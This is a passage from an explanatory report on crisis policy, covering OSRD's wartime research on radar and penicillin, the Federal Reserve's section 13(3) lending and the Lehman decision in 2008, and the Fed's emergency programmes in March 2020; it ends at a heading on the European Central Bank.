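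OSRD used parallel development for uncertain problems, running rival approaches at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose two methods each take a year to test and each has an even chance of working. Testing both at once gives a 75 percent chance of success after one year, while testing them in turn gives 50 percent after one year and 75 percent after two. But half the time the first method will work, and testing the second will have been unnecessary. Gross and Sampat (2021) argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that such duplication makes sense in a crisis because spending too much on research is likely to do far less harm than spending too little.

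The agency's malaria programme shows that a wide search can also miss its deadline. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but the most important result, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. The armed forces relied instead on atabrine, a German drug sold in the United States before the war, after researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

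OSRD kept working on a device after the laboratory had finished with it. One office found manufacturers to build enough units for a trial, which might mean a single radar set or thousands of rockets. Soldiers testing new equipment by themselves often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists to the front with the equipment.

### Microwave radar

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and detecting the reflections. Physicists understood the principle well before the war, but equipment working at very high frequencies was too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission led by Henry Tizard brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device for generating powerful microwaves. The magnetron became the basis of the American programme.

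NDRC put its microwave radar work at MIT, which had a few microwave specialists and was close to the sea and an airport for testing. The Radiation Laboratory, misnamed to hide what it did, opened on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists, five months after Roosevelt approved NDRC and several months before MIT had a final contract. By January 1941 the staff were testing radar sets on the roof, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft.

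Production took much longer to organise than the researchers expected. They had thought they could simply give manufacturers a working model to copy. But few companies had the facilities or experience, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Manufacturers therefore sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device and prepare drawings, then built and tested prototypes before setting up production lines. By 1943 much of the laboratory's work had moved from research to engineering, production and deployment.

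The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and supported more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the armed forces had bought over $3 billion of radar, which had barely featured in American military plans at the start of the war. OSRD's method deserves much of the credit, but the programme began with a British invention already shown to work.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. A decade later Howard Florey and Ernest Chain's laboratory at Oxford purified the active substance, penicillin, but could not make enough to test it in people. British drug companies were too stretched by the war to help. In 1941 Florey went to the United States, where he consulted an Agriculture Department laboratory with experience growing moulds. He also met A. N. Richards, the head of OSRD's medical committee, who promised to do everything possible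 to speed up production.

The committee backed two ways of making penicillin. Nine firms, two universities and the Agriculture Department tried to synthesise it chemically, which scientists had promised to do within months. The other approach was to grow natural penicillin, but it was difficult to grow enough. In late 1941 the committee brought the Agriculture Department's laboratory together with four reluctant drug companies (Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle). It passed technical information between them, arranged antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate, and helped them obtain equipment. The companies paid for their own work.

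While penicillin was scarce, the committee acquired the companies' output and gave it free to hospitals in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. The good results created military and civilian demand, and the War Production Board then recruited 20 firms to produce penicillin on a large scale. Some of the new capacity was at-risk investment, money spent on later steps before the outcome of earlier ones was known. The possibility that chemists could make the fermentation plants obsolete by synthesizing penicillin may have slowed investment in the plants. The simple arithmetic of parallel development does not include this disadvantage.

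Gross and Sampat report the following monthly output. One patient needed about a million units, which gives the last column.

| Date | Monthly output (units) | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

Gross and Sampat also write that by 1943 there was enough penicillin for Allied troops and civilians, but 425 treatments a month, the December figure, could not have met that demand. Either that figure is too low or supply became sufficient only in 1944. In both cases, mass production came two to three years after Florey's visit. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1.

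OSRD played little part in the final expansion of penicillin production, which depended on the War Production Board, the Defense Plant Corporation and the companies. Its main contribution was to get them started and to organise the clinical evidence. The programme to synthesise penicillin failed during the war, although its chemistry helped later researchers to develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

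### Where the model applies

Gross and Sampat think OSRD is often a better precedent for a crash research programme than the Manhattan Project, which politicians usually cite. The Manhattan Project had one goal and one customer, while OSRD pursued dozens of problems for several armed services. Gross and Sampat consider OSRD's approach most useful in an acute crisis that raises many urgent questions at once. During the Covid pandemic, for example, they would have wanted one agency to coordinate research on tests, treatments and safety in schools as well as vaccines.

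They are more doubtful about applying OSRD's model to climate change. OSRD's customers were armed forces that helped choose the research and then ordered the results. New energy technology has to suit private firms and households around the world, many of which have already paid for the equipment it would replace. OSRD also had an effectively unrestricted budget and staff whose friends and relatives were at war. The American research system was much smaller then, with dozens of capable universities rather than today's nearly 300 research universities, so one agency could more easily know who could do what.

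Much of what historians know about OSRD's methods comes from people who ran it, including Bush and the agency's secretary, Irvin Stewart. Gross and Sampat advise reading these accounts cautiously. They also leave open whether other crisis research programmes failed, and why, so the problem of selection applies to OSRD too.

### Costs and Senator Kilgore's criticism

By October 1941 OSRD's work had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. Research in other fields stopped or slowed, and conscription took young men who might otherwise have trained as scientists. The wartime laboratories trained many researchers and research managers, but Bush himself argued in 1945 that the government needed to remedy the war's disruption of science.

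For security, NDRC let its divisions share only the information their work required. Secrecy also complicated cooperation with Allied governments, and poor communication between British and American chemists was one reason the synthetic penicillin programme failed. Some medical contractors tested treatments on prisoners and people living in institutions, which would not be allowed today.

OSRD concentrated its research spending in a few institutions and states. MIT received 23 percent, and the California Institute of Technology received 17 percent, mostly for rockets. The ten largest university contractors together received 61.5 percent, and the ten largest firms 12.5 percent. Ten states received about 90 percent.

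Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, a New Deal Democrat, objected during the war that OSRD favoured big business and a handful of universities, and that many contracts turned publicly funded inventions into private property. He believed that leaving out small firms, independent inventors and less famous universities slowed the war effort. From 1942 he introduced a series of bills, and in 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would spread research money widely and keep the resulting patents in public hands.

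OSRD's leaders had expected criticism for this concentration. Stewart defended it by arguing that speed required giving each problem to the institution whose existing staff and facilities seemed likely to produce the best results soonest. Bush responded to Kilgore's plans for peacetime with his own 1945 report, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, which recommended that scientists direct public money for basic research to the best people and institutions. Roosevelt had formally requested the report, but Bush and other advisers drafted the request, partly to counter Kilgore's bills.

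Kilgore's complaint about universities fits the spending figures better than his complaint about big business. His objection to private patents did not apply to the radar and rocket laboratories at MIT and the California Institute of Technology, which received more than a third of the money under the short form. Nobody can say whether a wider search for talent would have produced weapons faster, but Bush did not think he had time for one.

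### Effects on regional invention

Kilgore also feared that wartime favouritism would leave invention and wealth concentrated for decades. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) tested this with records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and the patents that came from them. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology field in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They compared this share with the cluster's patenting in each year from 1930 to 1970, allowing for permanent differences between clusters and national changes from year to year.

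Patenting in clusters with larger and smaller OSRD shares followed parallel trends before 1940 and diverged afterwards. A doubling of a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, communications patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 was more than ten times its prewar level.

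The parallel trends before the war, and OSRD's choice of projects for military need rather than commercial potential, suggest that it did not just pick places that were about to flourish anyway. Gross and Sampat also find that neither later federal research money nor the wartime contractors' own patents explain the growth. They attribute it to new firms and firms that moved in, which gathered around the wartime work and learned from one another.

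Their method measures the widening gap between places, so it cannot distinguish new growth from growth the favoured counties drew away from others. A separate comparison suggests a national gain. In the technologies OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting rose over 50 percent more after the war than British and French patenting. Gross and Sampat conclude that Kilgore was right to worry about concentration, though they find it "hard to argue with the results" of Bush's choices. They are unsure that a similar programme would have the same regional effect now, because research is more global and many later attempts to create technology hubs have disappointed.

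## The Federal Reserve and Treasury in the 2008 financial crisis

Roosevelt had to create a new agency to commission wartime research, but in 2008 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) already had the staff, almost unlimited money and a legal power, dating from 1932, to lend to nearly anyone in an emergency. Over three days in September, the Fed let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The Treasury had no comparable power and had to ask Congress, which rejected the first proposal and took two weeks to agree.

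### Runs and the lender of last resort

Banks and investment firms borrow for short periods and hold assets that take years to pay off, so they have to keep replacing loans that fall due with new ones. In a run, lenders refuse to renew because each fears that the others will get out first. Lehman depended on repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm borrows cash, often overnight, and hands over securities as collateral. It had more than $200 billion in repos in early 2008. Investment banks had thought that lenders holding collateral would not run.

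A firm in a run may be illiquid, which means that it lacks cash, or insolvent, which means that it owes more than it owns. Here are two imaginary firms, in billions of dollars:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 5 |
| Long-term assets, if held until they pay off | 95 | 85 |
| Short-term borrowing | 60 | 60 |
| Long-term debt | 35 | 35 |
| Equity (assets minus debts) | 5 | −5 |

Suppose short-term lenders want $30 billion back from Firm A, which is solvent but has only $5 billion in cash. If it has to sell assets quickly at 80 percent of their value, it must sell $31.25 billion worth to raise the other $25 billion, and the $6.25 billion loss wipes out its equity. A central bank can prevent this by lending Firm A the $25 billion against its assets. Now suppose Firm B is insolvent but also has plenty of collateral. The central bank would probably get its money back if it lent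 to Firm B, but the loan would let some of Firm B's lenders leave with everything they were owed, and the remaining lenders would bear the whole loss.

A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to sound institutions when nobody else will. Henry Thornton described the role in 1802, and Walter Bagehot gave the classic account in 1873. In Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz quote a modern summary of Bagehot's rule, which is to lend early and freely to solvent firms, against good collateral and at high rates. The high rates deter firms that could borrow elsewhere.

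Solvency is hard to judge in a panic. According to Stories.Finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, Lehman had $26 billion of equity and $639 billion of assets, so a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets would have erased its equity. Nobody could price mortgage investments that precisely in September 2008.

### Section 13(3)

The Fed can lend to ordinary banks at any time through what it calls the discount window. In July 1932 Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act, which let the Fed lend to other borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Sastry (2018), in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, concludes that its framers wanted the Fed to be able to lend directly to the real economy in an emergency. By 2008 the section allowed a loan to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" on these main conditions:

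- at least five of the Fed's seven governors approved it
- the regional Reserve Bank making the loan had evidence that the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks
- a third party guaranteed the loan, or the borrower secured it "to the satisfaction of" that Reserve Bank

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a review of emergency lending, counts 123 loans to businesses under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act between 1932 and 1936, totaling $1.5 million. The borrowers included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. The Fed did not lend to nonbanks under that section again until 2008.

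Congress had loosened section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which governs the Fed's emergency lending, before the crisis. *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018) describes the changes. The three were the top lawyers at the Fed's board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, so they are defending their own advice. The 1932 text required both a guarantee and collateral, but from 1935 either was enough. In 1991, with the stock market crash of 1987 in mind, Congress dropped a restriction on collateral that had kept out securities firms. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it let the Fed's governors act by unanimous vote if fewer than five were available.

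### Thirteen months from the first run to Lehman

In *The First Year*, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge dates the crisis from August 2007, thirteen months before Lehman failed. That month the Fed urged banks to use the discount window and offered loans for up to 30 days instead of overnight. Many banks stayed away, because borrowing from the Fed made them look desperate. The Fed didn't find a way around this stigma until December, when it began auctioning the loans.

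On the same day in December, the Fed opened swap lines with the European and Swiss central banks. European banks had borrowed dollars to buy American assets, and their central banks could not print dollars. In a swap, the Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and both agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks and bears the loss if one defaults. The Fed eventually had lines with fourteen central banks, and the amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008. The swaps did not rely on section 13(3), and Alvarez and colleagues describe their legal basis as relatively straightforward.

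The Fed first used section 13(3) to rescue a firm on Friday 14 March 2008, when Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big Wall Street investment firms, ran out of lenders. The board had two vacancies, and one of its five governors was unreachable. The other four used a provision added after the 2001 attacks to act without the fifth, and voted unanimously for a loan to get Bear Stearns through the weekend. JPMorgan Chase then agreed to buy the firm with a further Fed loan of about $29 billion.

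Lehman lost its repo funding in the week of 8 September. Officials spent the weekend trying to sell it, but the British bank Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. The next day the Fed offered AIG a credit line and demanded a stake of about 79 percent in the company in return.

Lending to whole markets began at very different speeds, even though the Fed used section 13(3) each time.

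| Fed lending programme | Announced | First operation | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury securities lent to dealers | 11 March 2008 | 27 March 2008 | $235.5 billion |
| Overnight loans to dealers | 16 March 2008 | 17 March 2008 | $146.6 billion |
| Loans to buy money-market funds' assets | 19 September 2008 | 22 September 2008 | $152.1 billion |
| Purchases of companies' short-term debt | 7 October 2008 | 27 October 2008 | $348.2 billion |
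| Loans to buy securities backed by consumer and business debt | 25 November 2008 | March 2009 | $48.2 billion |

The overnight loans took one day to begin because they closely resembled the discount window. The last programme took about four months to begin and relied on private investors choosing to borrow. The Treasury had imagined it reaching $1 trillion, but it never reached $50 billion.

The Fed's response was extremely fast if measured from Lehman's failure, but not if measured from August 2007. *The First Year* argues that a shortage of cash that persists despite central bank lending is a sign of a deeper problem, such as hidden losses or too little capital. Judge thinks the Fed should have used its control over lending to make firms reveal their risks, and worked with other regulators to get those firms to raise capital. The Fed could have asked for information without a new law,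 though no one can know how much difference the answers would have made. According to Money and Banking, one measure of the financial system's capital shortfall had already passed $900 billion by the end of July 2008.

### New uses for old powers

Section 13(3) let the Fed lend but not buy assets, and JPMorgan did not want all of Bear Stearns's mortgage investments. The New York Fed therefore created a company, Maiden Lane, and lent it $28.8 billion to buy the unwanted ones. JPMorgan lent it another $1 billion and agreed to be repaid last, so it would have lost that money before the Fed lost anything. The Fed later used two more such companies for AIG. The Fed's lawyers regard these arrangements as secured loans, while the Congressional Research Service points out that they let the Fed buy assets in practice.

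Commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to pay wages and suppliers, posed a different problem because much of it has no collateral. The Fed's lawyers reasoned that a guarantee is a kind of insurance. The Fed charged every company a fee, with an extra premium for unsecured paper, and its lawyers counted the pool of fees as the security that the law required. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, objects that the fee rested on dubious assumptions about how many companies would default.

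Money-market funds lend savers' cash for short periods and promise to keep each share worth a dollar. On 16 September, a large fund that held Lehman's debt broke that promise, and investors rushed to withdraw from others. On 19 September, the Treasury offered the funds a guarantee backed only by the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which held about $50 billion. Congress had created it in 1934 to stabilise the dollar. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, reasoned that if money-market funds had to dump their assets, the economy would suffer and the dollar would fall.

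The guarantee stopped the run. Two weeks later, Congress let the guarantee continue and prohibited the Treasury from using the fund that way again.

Courts hardly tested the legality of these measures. AIG's former chief executive sued through his company over the Fed's demand for AIG shares. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, and in 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim because his company had no standing to bring it. Alvarez and colleagues correctly call the challenge unsuccessful, but the appeals court did not decide whether the Fed could lawfully take the shares.

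### The bank rescue law

On 20 September Paulson sent Congress a three-page draft that would let him spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets without court review. Negotiators added oversight and required the money to be released in stages, but the House rejected the bill 228 to 205 on 29 September. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 777 points that day, about 7 percent. The Senate then passed a version that added tax breaks and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. The House passed it 263 to 171 on 3 October.

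Money and Banking credits the market fall with prompting the second vote. That is plausible, but the bill had also become more generous by then, so the fall may not explain every changed vote.

The law set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to buy troubled assets, but the Treasury soon used it mainly to buy shares in banks. Buying assets at a fair price would give Firm B in the earlier example more cash but leave its equity at −$5 billion, because the firm would only be exchanging one asset for another. Paying $10 billion for new shares in the firm would raise its equity to $5 billion. Buying shares was also much quicker than pricing thousands of complicated securities. On 14 October, eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would invest up to $250 billion in banks, half of it in nine large ones.

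Paulson could change course without another vote because the law's definition of troubled assets included any other financial instrument whose purchase he judged necessary for stability, after consulting the Fed's chairman. Some members of Congress who had voted for this wording criticised the change. A sunset clause ended the power to make new purchases in October 2010.

### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

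Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, has said repeatedly that he wanted to save Lehman but that it had too little collateral for the loan it needed. Alvarez and colleagues add that section 13(3) allows loans, not gifts, so the Fed must reasonably expect full repayment. AIG could pledge valuable insurance subsidiaries, while Lehman needed an open-ended guarantee and had large hidden losses.

Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputed this in more than 200 pages. He estimated that Lehman's assets and liabilities were each worth about $570 billion. Of the liabilities, $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. Even if every other lender had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have pledged $570 billion of assets as collateral. Ball thinks it would have needed only about $88 billion to survive for weeks or months. It had at least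 $131 billion of assets that the Fed's overnight lending programme for dealers already accepted.

That calculation depends on what Lehman's assets were worth. Ball puts its equity between −$2 billion and $13 billion. The economists Cline and Gagnon, in *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives*, judge that it was probably deeply insolvent, with a net worth between −$100 billion and −$200 billion. In Ball's extreme run, a net worth of −$100 billion would leave about $470 billion of collateral, still just enough, but −$200 billion would leave only $370 billion, which is too little. Bankers who met at the New York Fed on 12 September could not agree whether Lehman was solvent, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

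The documents support Ball's account. He found no pre-bankruptcy discussion of legal barriers to a loan, and very little about Lehman's collateral. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He first mentioned inadequate collateral on 7 October, and later said he regretted not having been more straightforward in September. When the commission asked him how large the shortfall was in dollars, he did not give a figure. Thomas Baxter, one of the three lawyers who defend the decision, testified that the Fed had never seriously considered lending to the parent company.

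The thin record may only mean that people were in a hurry. *Six years after Lehman, debating Fed independence and bank insolvency* (Pathe, 2014) relays a *New York Times* report that two teams at the New York Fed thought a rescue was possible. A Fed lawyer told them there was no time for a written analysis, and their findings never reached the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner. But the Fed also actively restricted Lehman's access to its lending that weekend. It refused to let Lehman's London business use the dealer programme, though it gave Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley that access a week later. It also limited the collateral that Lehman's New York business could pledge to assets already on its books that Friday.

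The wording of section 13(3) also gave the Fed considerable discretion. An earlier proposal, which would have given this lending power to a different agency, required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured, but section 13(3) omits those words. In Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…*, one scholar calls the idea that the law barred a loan to Lehman "pure spin", because the Reserve Bank itself decides whether collateral is satisfactory. Another replies that the Fed must genuinely believe the collateral is sufficient, and that it thought Lehman was deeply insolvent.

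Ball has the stronger legal argument. The Fed probably could have lent to Lehman, and there is little sign that it refused for legal reasons. Ball finds that Paulson made the decision not to lend, though he had no legal authority over Fed loans. Paulson had taken over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only a week earlier and did not want to be "Mr. Bailout". Ball also thinks officials underestimated the damage that Lehman's bankruptcy would do.

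Whether rescuing Lehman would have been wise is much less certain. Money and Banking argues that lending to insolvent firms makes every borrower look insolvent, so healthy firms stop borrowing, and that several larger firms would soon have needed help anyway. Ball answers that even a few months would have allowed a more orderly closure, but he cannot show that Congress would have used the time to provide capital for the other firms.

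### Results and costs

Lending under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Borrowers repaid all of it with interest, and the Congressional Research Service puts the Fed's profit at more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG. The Treasury also got back more than it had invested in banks. These profits depended on markets recovering, so they don't prove that the loans were safe. Ball thinks the Fed could have lost substantial sums on Bear Stearns if markets had not recovered. The rescue did not prevent the worst American recession since the 1930s.

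Rescues create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses. The Congressional Research Service (2013) explains that lenders have less reason to watch a firm's risks if they expect the government to protect them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says in *Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy and the Financial Crisis* that Lehman's managers, creditors and possible buyers expected the same treatment as Bear Stearns. If so, the rescue of Bear Stearns in March made Lehman's failure in September more of a shock.

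Homeowners waited longer than banks for help and got less. In February 2009, four months after it had begun investing in banks, the Treasury announced a TARP programme to reduce monthly payments for three to four million borrowers at risk of losing their homes. By the end of 2010, only about half a million had lasting reductions. The programme fell short partly because it was harder to administer. The Treasury could settle terms with nine bank chiefs in an afternoon, but mortgage companies had to check each borrower's income and papers. The shortfall also reflected officials' choice of priorities, since they had spent more than a year preparing ways to lend to financial firms and had prepared much less for households.

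### The limits Congress added in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept the Fed's power to lend to whole markets but stopped it from rescuing single firms. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act now requires a programme with "broad-based eligibility", which the Fed's own 2015 rule defines as at least five eligible borrowers. The Fed may not lend to a failing company or take assets off one company's books. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, the collateral must be enough to protect taxpayers, and the Fed must publish borrowers' names a year after a programme closes. Publishing the names makes the Fed more accountable, but it could bring back the stigma that kept banks away from the discount window in 2007.

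The Fed was still able to reopen several of its 2008 programmes within days in March 2020. The Dodd-Frank Act also gives the government a procedure for closing a single firm like AIG in an orderly way. Bernanke thought this made the old rescue power unnecessary, but Alvarez and colleagues point out that no one has tested the procedure. If it failed, officials who wanted to rescue the firm would need a new law from Congress, which took thirteen days to pass one in 2008.

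## Central banks in March 2020

Over twenty days in March 2020, the Fed cut interest rates almost to zero, promised to buy government bonds without a fixed limit, and announced six emergency lending programmes under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, four of which revived programmes from 2008. It was much slower to help mid-sized firms, states and cities. Its programmes for them opened in late May and July and lent less than 3 percent of what they could have.

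### From the first rate cut to the CARES Act

China locked down Wuhan in late January. Expected stock-market volatility began rising sharply around 19 February, according to Haas, Neely and Emmons (2020) in *Responses of International Central Banks to the COVID-19 Crisis*. The Fed first acted thirteen days later. Clarida, Duygan-Bump and Scotti (2021), in *The COVID-19 Crisis and the Federal Reserve's Policy Response*, describe the sequence of actions that followed. Clarida was the Fed's vice chair at the time.

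- 3 March: the Fed cut its main interest rate by half a percentage point at an unscheduled meeting.
- 9 and 12 March: it offered securities dealers larger and longer repo loans.
- 15 March, a Sunday: it cut the rate by another full point, to between 0 and 0.25 percent, and promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasury bonds and $200 billion of mortgage securities. It also eased the terms of its loans to banks and of its swap lines with five foreign central banks.
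- 17 March: it revived its 2008 programmes for lending to dealers and buying commercial paper.
- 18 March: it revived its loans to buy money-market funds' assets.
- 19 March: it opened swap lines with nine more central banks.
- 23 March: it promised to buy bonds "in the amounts needed", revived its loans to buy securities backed by consumer and business debt, and announced two programmes for corporate bonds. It said a Main Street programme for smaller firms would follow.
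- 27 March: the CARES Act became law, giving the Treasury up to $500 billion, mostly to absorb losses on Fed programmes.
- 9 April: the Fed announced the Main Street programme, another for states and cities, and a third to finance banks' payroll loans to small businesses.

The 15 March package did not calm investors, although the Fed had brought forward a meeting planned for 17 and 18 March to announce it before Asian markets opened. On 16 March the Dow fell nearly 3,000 points, and American Action Forum's *Timeline* (2020) records the steepest drop in share prices since 1987. Haas and colleagues cannot tell whether investors thought the package too timid or took it as a sign that the economy was worse than they knew. Most American measures of credit stress peaked in the following week, as the Fed added its lending programmes.

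The Fed also had more success persuading banks to borrow than in 2007. It lowered the discount-window rate so that banks no longer paid much more there than in the market, and more than 900 of them borrowed in the first six months.

### The comparison with 2008

The New York Fed's *Federal Reserve 13(3) Facilities Announced during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) matches the four revived programmes with their originals, and a New York Fed table (2021) gives their opening dates. Here the earlier crisis starts in August 2007 and the later one on 19 February 2020.

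| Programme | Start of crisis to first design | Announcement to first use, 2008 | Start of crisis to relaunch | Announcement to first use, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to dealers | 7 months (16 March 2008) | 1 day | 27 days (17 March 2020) | 3 days |
| Loans to buy money-market funds' assets | 13 months (19 September 2008) | 3 days | 28 days (18 March 2020) | 5 days |
| Purchases of commercial paper | 14 months (7 October 2008) | 20 days | 27 days (17 March 2020) | 28 days |
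| Loans to buy securities backed by consumer and business debt | 15 months (25 November 2008) | about 4 months | 33 days (23 March 2020) | 86 days |

The Fed responded faster in 2020 than in 2008, and it saved almost all of that time before announcing its programmes. Once it had announced a programme, it opened it no faster than in 2008, except for the last programme. Haas and colleagues credit the faster response to officials' experience from 2008, which meant they did not have to invent the programmes or wonder whether they would work.

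The table overstates the improvement, however. The 2008 crisis spread from one market to the next over more than a year, and the Fed announced its programme for money-market funds only three days after investors began to run on them. In 2020 the pandemic hit every market within a month, and central bankers everywhere knew they faced the same problem, whereas in 2008 the European and Japanese central banks had at first considered the crisis mostly American and British.

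The revived programmes also lent much less than the originals. Loans to dealers peaked at $33 billion, less than a quarter of their 2008 peak. Commercial paper purchases peaked at $4 billion, about 1 percent of their earlier peak.

### The strain in the Treasury market

Frightened investors usually buy Treasury bonds, and they did so until about 9 March, when the ten-year yield fell to a record low of 0.54 percent. Then many investors began selling Treasuries to raise cash. They sold them to dealers, who hold bonds until they find another buyer. Dealers can hold only so many because they must finance the bonds and have limited capital to cover losses. In March investors sold more than dealers could handle, according to the New York Fed's *Policy Actions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), a collection of studies by Fed economists.

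The Fed first tried lending to the dealers. Suppose a dealer has room for $10 billion of bonds and has already bought that much from customers. A repo loan gives the dealer cash, but the bonds stay on its books, so it still has no room for more. If the Fed buys $4 billion of the bonds outright, the dealer can take another $4 billion from its customers. Dealers' lack of room may be why strains continued to grow even after the Fed offered $1 trillion a day in overnight repo loans, far more than dealers wanted.

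The Fed's purchases soon exceeded $100 billion a day. It adjusted them based on measures of how well the market was working, and slowed them as trading recovered. On 31 March it also let foreign central banks borrow dollars against their Treasury bonds, so that they would not need to sell the bonds.

### The promise to buy corporate bonds

Large companies generally repay old bonds by selling new ones. If investors doubt that a company can do this, they demand higher interest or refuse to lend, and a sound company may default. Suppose investors see a 5 percent chance that a company will fail to refinance within a year, and expect to lose 40 percent of their money if it fails. Their expected loss is 2 percent, so they want roughly two percentage points of extra interest. If the Fed credibly promises to buy the company's new bonds, the chance of failure falls to almost nothing, and most of the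 extra interest can disappear before the Fed buys any.

The New York Fed estimates that between 20 February and 21 March, the extra interest investors demanded on corporate bonds over similar Treasuries rose by 2 percentage points for the safest companies and 3.7 for the riskiest investment-grade companies. It also found that 358 listed companies, which together employed more than 21 million people, had bonds due in 2020 or 2021.

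On 23 March the Fed announced that it would buy both new bonds from companies and existing ones from investors. The New York Fed's economists conclude that the announcement had a "dramatic effect" on prices and trading, and that companies began issuing bonds again. The Fed did not start buying until 12 May, when it bought exchange-traded funds that hold bonds. It could buy these funds sooner than the bonds themselves. It bought its first individual bond on 16 June. It spent about $14 billion of a possible $750 billion and never bought a new bond from a company.

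The Treasury promised to absorb the first $75 billion of losses, which let the Fed lend up to $750 billion, ten times that amount, against investment-grade bonds. The Fed lent through a company it had created for the purpose, as it had with Maiden Lane in 2008.

The timing fits the theory that the promise lowered borrowing costs, but the Fed removed the limit on its Treasury purchases on the same day, and Congress passed the CARES Act four days later. Another study in the New York Fed's collection separates these influences better. It examines the revived programme for securities backed by consumer and business debt, and compares securities that qualified with those that did not. Both benefited from the general good news, but the extra interest on qualifying securities fell significantly more when the Fed announced the programme, and again when it expanded it. The study found no significant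 effect on the number of securities issued. Such a promise can apparently make borrowing cheaper, but it is less clear that it increases borrowing.

### Main Street, states and cities

The Fed had no 2008 version of these programmes to copy.

| New programme | Announced | Opened | Limit | Peak use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to banks against small firms' payroll loans | 9 April | 16 April | none of its own | $90.6 billion |
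| Purchases of existing corporate bonds | 23 March | 12 May | $750 billion, shared with new bonds | $14.3 billion |
| Purchases of new corporate bonds | 23 March | 29 June | shared, as above | none |
| Municipal lending | 9 April | 26 May | $500 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Main Street | 9 April | 6 July | $600 billion | $16.5 billion |

How quickly the Fed opened a programme seems to have depended more on how closely the task resembled its ordinary lending than on whether it had a precedent. The payroll programme was new but opened in a week, because the Fed was lending to banks, as it does every day, and the government guaranteed the payroll loans that served as collateral. The programme for consumer and business debt took 86 days to open, even though the Fed had run it before.

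Under the Main Street Lending Program, the Fed bought 95 percent of each loan that a bank made to a mid-sized firm, and the bank kept 5 percent. A bank lending $10 million risked only $500,000 of its own money. It also knew far more than the Fed about whether the firm would repay, so it had a reason to use the programme for its weakest borrowers. Liang (2020) lists this adverse selection among the programme's economic design problems, along with the difficulty of directing loans to firms that needed them. Stricter terms would protect the Fed but drive away borrowers. The Fed changed the terms repeatedly, yet Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, suggests that they remained less attractive than private credit.

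By the time it ended, the Main Street Lending Program had supported loans of $17.5 billion to more than 2,400 borrowers and co-borrowers (Arseneau, Fillat and colleagues, 2022, *The Main Street Lending Program*). That was about 3 percent of the program's limit. The economy had lost more than 22 million jobs in the first two months of the crisis, before the program opened.

The municipal programme offered loans to states and to large cities and counties at deliberately high interest rates. It lent to only two borrowers, the state of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, and used just over 1 percent of its limit. Its low use is easier to defend, because state and local governments issued more bonds in 2020 than they had in a decade. The New York Fed reports research suggesting that the programme helped the market to recover, though it is harder to show that it saved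 public-sector jobs. Small firms can't sell bonds to reassured investors and depend instead on banks, which were tightening their lending standards for businesses.

### The European Central Bank and the Bank of England

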